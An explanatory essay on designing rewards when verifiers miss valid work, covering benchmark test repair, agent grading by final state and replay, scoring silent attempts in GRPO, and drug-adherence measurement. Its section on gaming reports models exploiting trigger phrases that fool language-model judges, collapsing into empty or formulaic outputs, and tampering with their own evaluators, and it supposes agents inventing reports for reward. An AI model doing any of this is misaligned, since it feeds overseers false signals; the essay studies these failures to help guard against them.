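The gap between the models grew from 14 to 36 points. If the newly accepted patches are correct, the old tests had hidden much of the stronger model's lead. The researchers haven't independently measured the final benchmark's error rate. Claude Opus 5.5 helped refine some tests and descriptions, which could have biased them toward its own reading of the tasks.

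Repair saved many tasks that the researchers' earlier, stricter screening would have discarded, since only 68 of the 202 would have passed it. In a human-reviewed sample, the judges caught 49 of the 51 faulty tasks, but they also wasted some effort by sending 7 of the 14 sound ones for repair.

OpenAI would rather have experienced developers write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. The tests in these benchmarks can still be too weak, as DeepSWE's were for some tasks.

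For agents that use tools, the equivalent repair is to compare the final state of a database with the state the task requires. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks that does this and lets the agent ask extra questions. In 30 tasks, a grader also checks the final message, because the database can't show whether the agent told the customer something important. According to *OfficePrism* (2026), comparing states prevents harmless differences in wording from counting as failures and also exposes changes that the agent requested but that never took effect.

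But a correct final state can hide harm done along the way. In *NFTBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that manage NFTs, digital tokens that represent ownership of unique assets. An agent can grant another account permission to transfer a token and later revoke it. The final records are correct, but the other account could have taken the token in the meantime. A grader that checked only the final state missed 239 of 254 such runs.

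Wang and colleagues' own grader replays the whole run. It checks the goal at the end and a list of rules that must hold throughout, such as which accounts the agent may use and which assets must not move. Across 15 models, it caught 63 failures that a final-state check missed. It doesn't require a fixed sequence of steps, so an unusual route can pass if it breaks none of the rules.

Some graders need to assess the route an agent took, for example to judge how efficiently it worked. *DynSTEER* (2026) warns that comparing each run with a single reference path penalizes legitimate strategies. *AgentLens* (2026) proposes merging several successful runs into a branching reference, and treats two search commands with the same purpose as the same step. But a route enters this reference only after a run that used it has passed the tests, so the reference omits any route the tests reject.

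In medicine, the equivalent is to measure drug levels instead of bottle openings. *Adherence to Oral Chemotherapy in Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia during Maintenance Therapy*, a review, found non-adherence ranging from 21% to 58% across studies when measured by bottle caps, and from 21% to 41% when measured by low levels of the drug's breakdown products. These ranges don't show whether the two methods identified the same patients. Measuring drug levels also costs more and usually can't show when someone took each dose, so it suits occasional checks better than a daily reward.

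### Scoring silence as unknown

A reward of zero treats an unregistered attempt as a failure. A designer can treat it as unknown instead, but the learner still has to receive something, and the choice matters. The table shows what each route would earn on average in the two-route example if the learner used both equally:

| Treatment of an unregistered attempt | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| **Score it zero** | 0.70 | 0.63 |
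| **Drop it** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Drop it on route B only** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Give all of them one expected value** | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| **Use a separate expected value for each route** | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **True success rate** | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Dropping every unregistered attempt leaves only successes, which all have the same score, so GRPO learns nothing from them. Dropping unregistered attempts only on route B removes its real failures along with the successes the sensor missed. Route B would then average 1.00 even if it succeeded one time in ten, and the learner would move toward it.

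A masked attempt still counts as zero in the group's average, but training ignores its own advantage. In the earlier group of 20 attempts, each accepted attempt has an advantage of +0.73. Masking the rejected attempts leaves an average advantage of +0.51 on route A and +0.44 on route B. No attempt directly pushes route B down, and the gap between the routes shrinks from about 0.2 to 0.07, but training still favors route A, the worse route.

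Masking may do better when the missing score has little to do with the route. Some training systems mask responses that hit a length limit before giving an answer. Gupta and Joshi report that this helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

The expected value of an unregistered attempt is the chance that it was valid, which is 40% across both routes in the example. Giving every unregistered attempt 0.40 corrects the overall average but leaves route A ahead. Giving unregistered attempts 0 on route A and 0.73 on route B corrects both routes' averages and puts the routes in the right order.

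Scoring silence at its expected value also weakens the incentive to succeed. On route B, a failure now scores 0.73 and a success averages 0.92, a difference of 0.19, compared with 0.70 when silence scored zero. If the learner starts to fail more often, fewer of its silent attempts will be valid, and the designer will have to keep lowering the value. Dividing registered rewards by the route's sensitivity, as in the previous section, avoids this because failures still receive nothing. If route B never registers, that method fails, and an expected value would give 0.90 to every attempt, even when the learner does nothing.

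Estimating the expected value is hard without an audit. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier from confirmed positive cases and unlabeled ones. A standard version assumes the confirmed cases are a random subset of all positive cases. A sensor's blind spot violates that assumption, because most registered successes come from route A. The classifier would learn to recognize route A and give route B's successes too little credit.

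Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, compared several rewards for unverified answers. Their system trains on math problems without an answer key. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and proof software tries to verify the most common answer. If it succeeds, attempts with that answer get a reward of 1. If it fails, the answer may be wrong, or the software may have been unable to translate or prove it. These are the average scores on nine benchmarks:

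| Reward when verification fails | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero for every attempt** | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| **Credit for the most common answer** | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| **Credit for a random answer** | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| **The researchers' method, ResZero** | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| **Training with correct answers instead** | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Giving every attempt zero has the same effect on the rewards as dropping the problem. Crediting the most common answer was much worse for both Qwen models, which then solved none of the problems in two sets from a hard competition. Assuming an answer is right when the sensor is silent can therefore do more damage than learning nothing from the silence.

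ResZero slightly penalizes the most common answer and divides credit among the others by how often they occur, so that the rewards add up to zero. This keeps the model learning, but it can penalize a correct answer that the software failed to prove. GRPO's normalization can enlarge that penalty. If four attempts agree and the other four each give a different answer, the four that agree get a raw reward of −0.0025 and the others get +0.0025, but normalization turns these into advantages of about −1 and +1.

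Training can also skip doubtful cases. In *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a score for each verdict determines whether training uses it, consults a second verifier, or makes no update. If the second verifier is consulted, it must agree with the first for an update to happen. With a small model on grade-school math, the system used 41% of the possible updates, and 7.0% of those pushed in the wrong direction, 2.6 percentage points lower than with a random selection of the same size. Successes in the first verifier's blind spot would still go unrewarded, since training makes no update when the first verifier rejects a success and the second accepts it.

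### When rejection is the reliable verdict

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* addresses the opposite problem from a blind spot, in which only rejections can be trusted. Across five benchmarks, 20% to 78% of accepted answers were wrong. Nearly all rejected answers were wrong, though the researchers assume this for tests and constraint checks, rather than measuring it, because each checks a necessary condition.

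The paper's method only penalizes rejected answers. It scales each penalty by the share of the group that passed, so a group in which every attempt fails has no effect. On one set of programming problems, the results depended on how many attempts the model could make:

| Training | One attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| **GRPO** | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
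| **Penalties only** | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

The model trained only with penalties kept a wider range of solutions but was much less likely to succeed on the first try.

When a sensor has a blind spot, masking (rewarding accepted work and ignoring rejected work) still favors the route the sensor registers, because rewarding a known success draws probability away from the routes it doesn't register. The reverse approach, penalizing a known failure, leaves every other route open.

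### Letting people and agents report unseen work

Someone who knows that the sensor missed their work can report it. In *Supporting Treatment Adherence Readiness through Training (START) for patients with HIV*, a trial protocol, researchers track adherence with bottle caps, then adjust the count after asking patients whether they removed several doses at once or opened the bottle without taking any in the past two weeks. *Increasing Antiretroviral Adherence for HIV-Positive African Americans (Project Rise)* and *Culturally Relevant Africultural Coping Moderates the Association Between Discrimination and Antiretroviral Adherence* describe the same kind of adjustment. The START and Project Rise protocols cite evidence that the adjustment strengthens the relationship between recorded adherence and viral load, which doesn't depend on the cap.

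Patients may forget, or may want to please the researchers. If a report also earns a reward, they have a reason to invent one, and so does an AI agent. A designer can deter this by checking a random share of reports against a reference standard. Suppose each accepted report earns 1, the designer checks a share *r*, and a check exposes a false report with probability *d*. Exposure costs the reporter the reward and a further penalty *F*. A false report then earns an average of

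1 − *r* × *d* × (1 + *F*)

With *d* at 90% and a penalty of 9, lying stops being worthwhile when the designer checks about 11% of reports. With no extra penalty, even checking every report wouldn't be quite enough.

Honest reporters also lose some reward, because the check can be wrong. If it wrongly contradicts 5% of true reports, they lose an average of 0.05/0.9, or about 6% of their reward, at the lowest checking rate that deters lying. Raising the penalty lets the designer check fewer reports, so fewer honest reporters are penalized, but each loses more and the average loss doesn't fall.

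A clinic has good reasons not to penalize patients. It can ask for reports without attaching any reward to them and use random checks to learn how reliable they are. In the 99DOTS study, urine tests showed how reliable health workers' reports were.

Reports can also reveal routes that nobody has thought of. An agent could explain how it did a task and supply a command that demonstrates the result. If the check confirms a new route, the designer can change the sensor to accept it, and agents that use that route later won't have to report anything.

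### Does every loosening invite gaming?

One objection to all these repairs is that a learner will exploit whatever the designer allows, and Gupta and Joshi's survey gives this some support. In one study, single symbols or stock opening phrases made language-model judges accept wrong answers at average rates of 81% for Llama-3-70B, 67% for Qwen2.5-72B and 15% for GPT-4o. When a model trained against a vulnerable judge, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

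A learner can exploit an error only if it can find the trigger and produce it often enough. In one set of programming problems, incomplete tests raised the training reward without lowering performance on held-out tests, and the errors didn't grow over 800 training steps. The danger therefore depends on what the designer loosens. A rule that ignores a final period gives a learner much less to exploit than a language model that can approve any text.

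Strict sensors can also encourage gaming. Gupta and Joshi report that models able to tamper with their own evaluator did so most readily when legitimate reward was scarce, and rejecting valid work makes it scarcer. No experiment in the survey directly tests whether rejecting valid work leads to more tampering, but the possibility weakens the case for treating strictness as the safe choice.

Defenses reduce the risk but don't remove it. Training a judge on known trigger phrases cut its average number of wrong acceptances from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that occurred without this training. A new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time. Only seven of the surveyed studies tested defenses against exploitable errors during training, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

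Because the evidence is so uneven, Gupta and Joshi propose that researchers report the following:

| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| **Verifier** | Its version, settings and method of extracting answers, and separately the grader used for final results |
| **Verifier errors** | False-positive and false-negative rates on the model's own outputs, early and late in training; whether errors are random or systematic; deliberate attempts to fool model-based verifiers |
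| **Training** | An oracle reward beside the training reward; the final and best versions of the model; success in one attempt and in several; variation between runs |
| **Evaluation** | More than one model family; comparison runs with random and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| **Rewards without an answer key** | How often the rewards are correct, as well as the guessed answers |
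| **Data** | Audited reference answers; released verdicts and code |

A designer who loosens a sensor can use the same list before and after the change. If the sensor has a blind spot, the list should also include the sensor's sensitivity on each route and how often the learner takes that route.

### Choosing a repair by cause

If the sensor registers the work but misreads its form, such as a stray space, an equivalent unit or an unexpected function name, the designer should fix the reading rule first. This takes little work, and rewritten answers can test whether the new rule accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. A second checker would add running costs and might accept wrong answers that a better rule would still reject.

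If the sensor misses a whole route to the result, it is usually better to test the result itself and list the few things that mustn't happen on the way. If nobody can write such a test, the next choice is to add a second sensor with a different blind spot. The designer should measure the second sensor's errors on rejected work, especially if most of that work is bad. If the original sensor sometimes detects the route and the designer can recognize it, weighting the route's rewards can help in the meantime.

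For some work, no affordable sensor exists. The designer can then accept reports and check a random share, or leave the work out of the score and say so. Leaving the work out of training doesn't protect it, because the learner will still shift toward other routes that are rewarded. A clinic whose patients fill weekly pill organizers might do better to stop rewarding bottle openings and test for the drug at a few unannounced visits.
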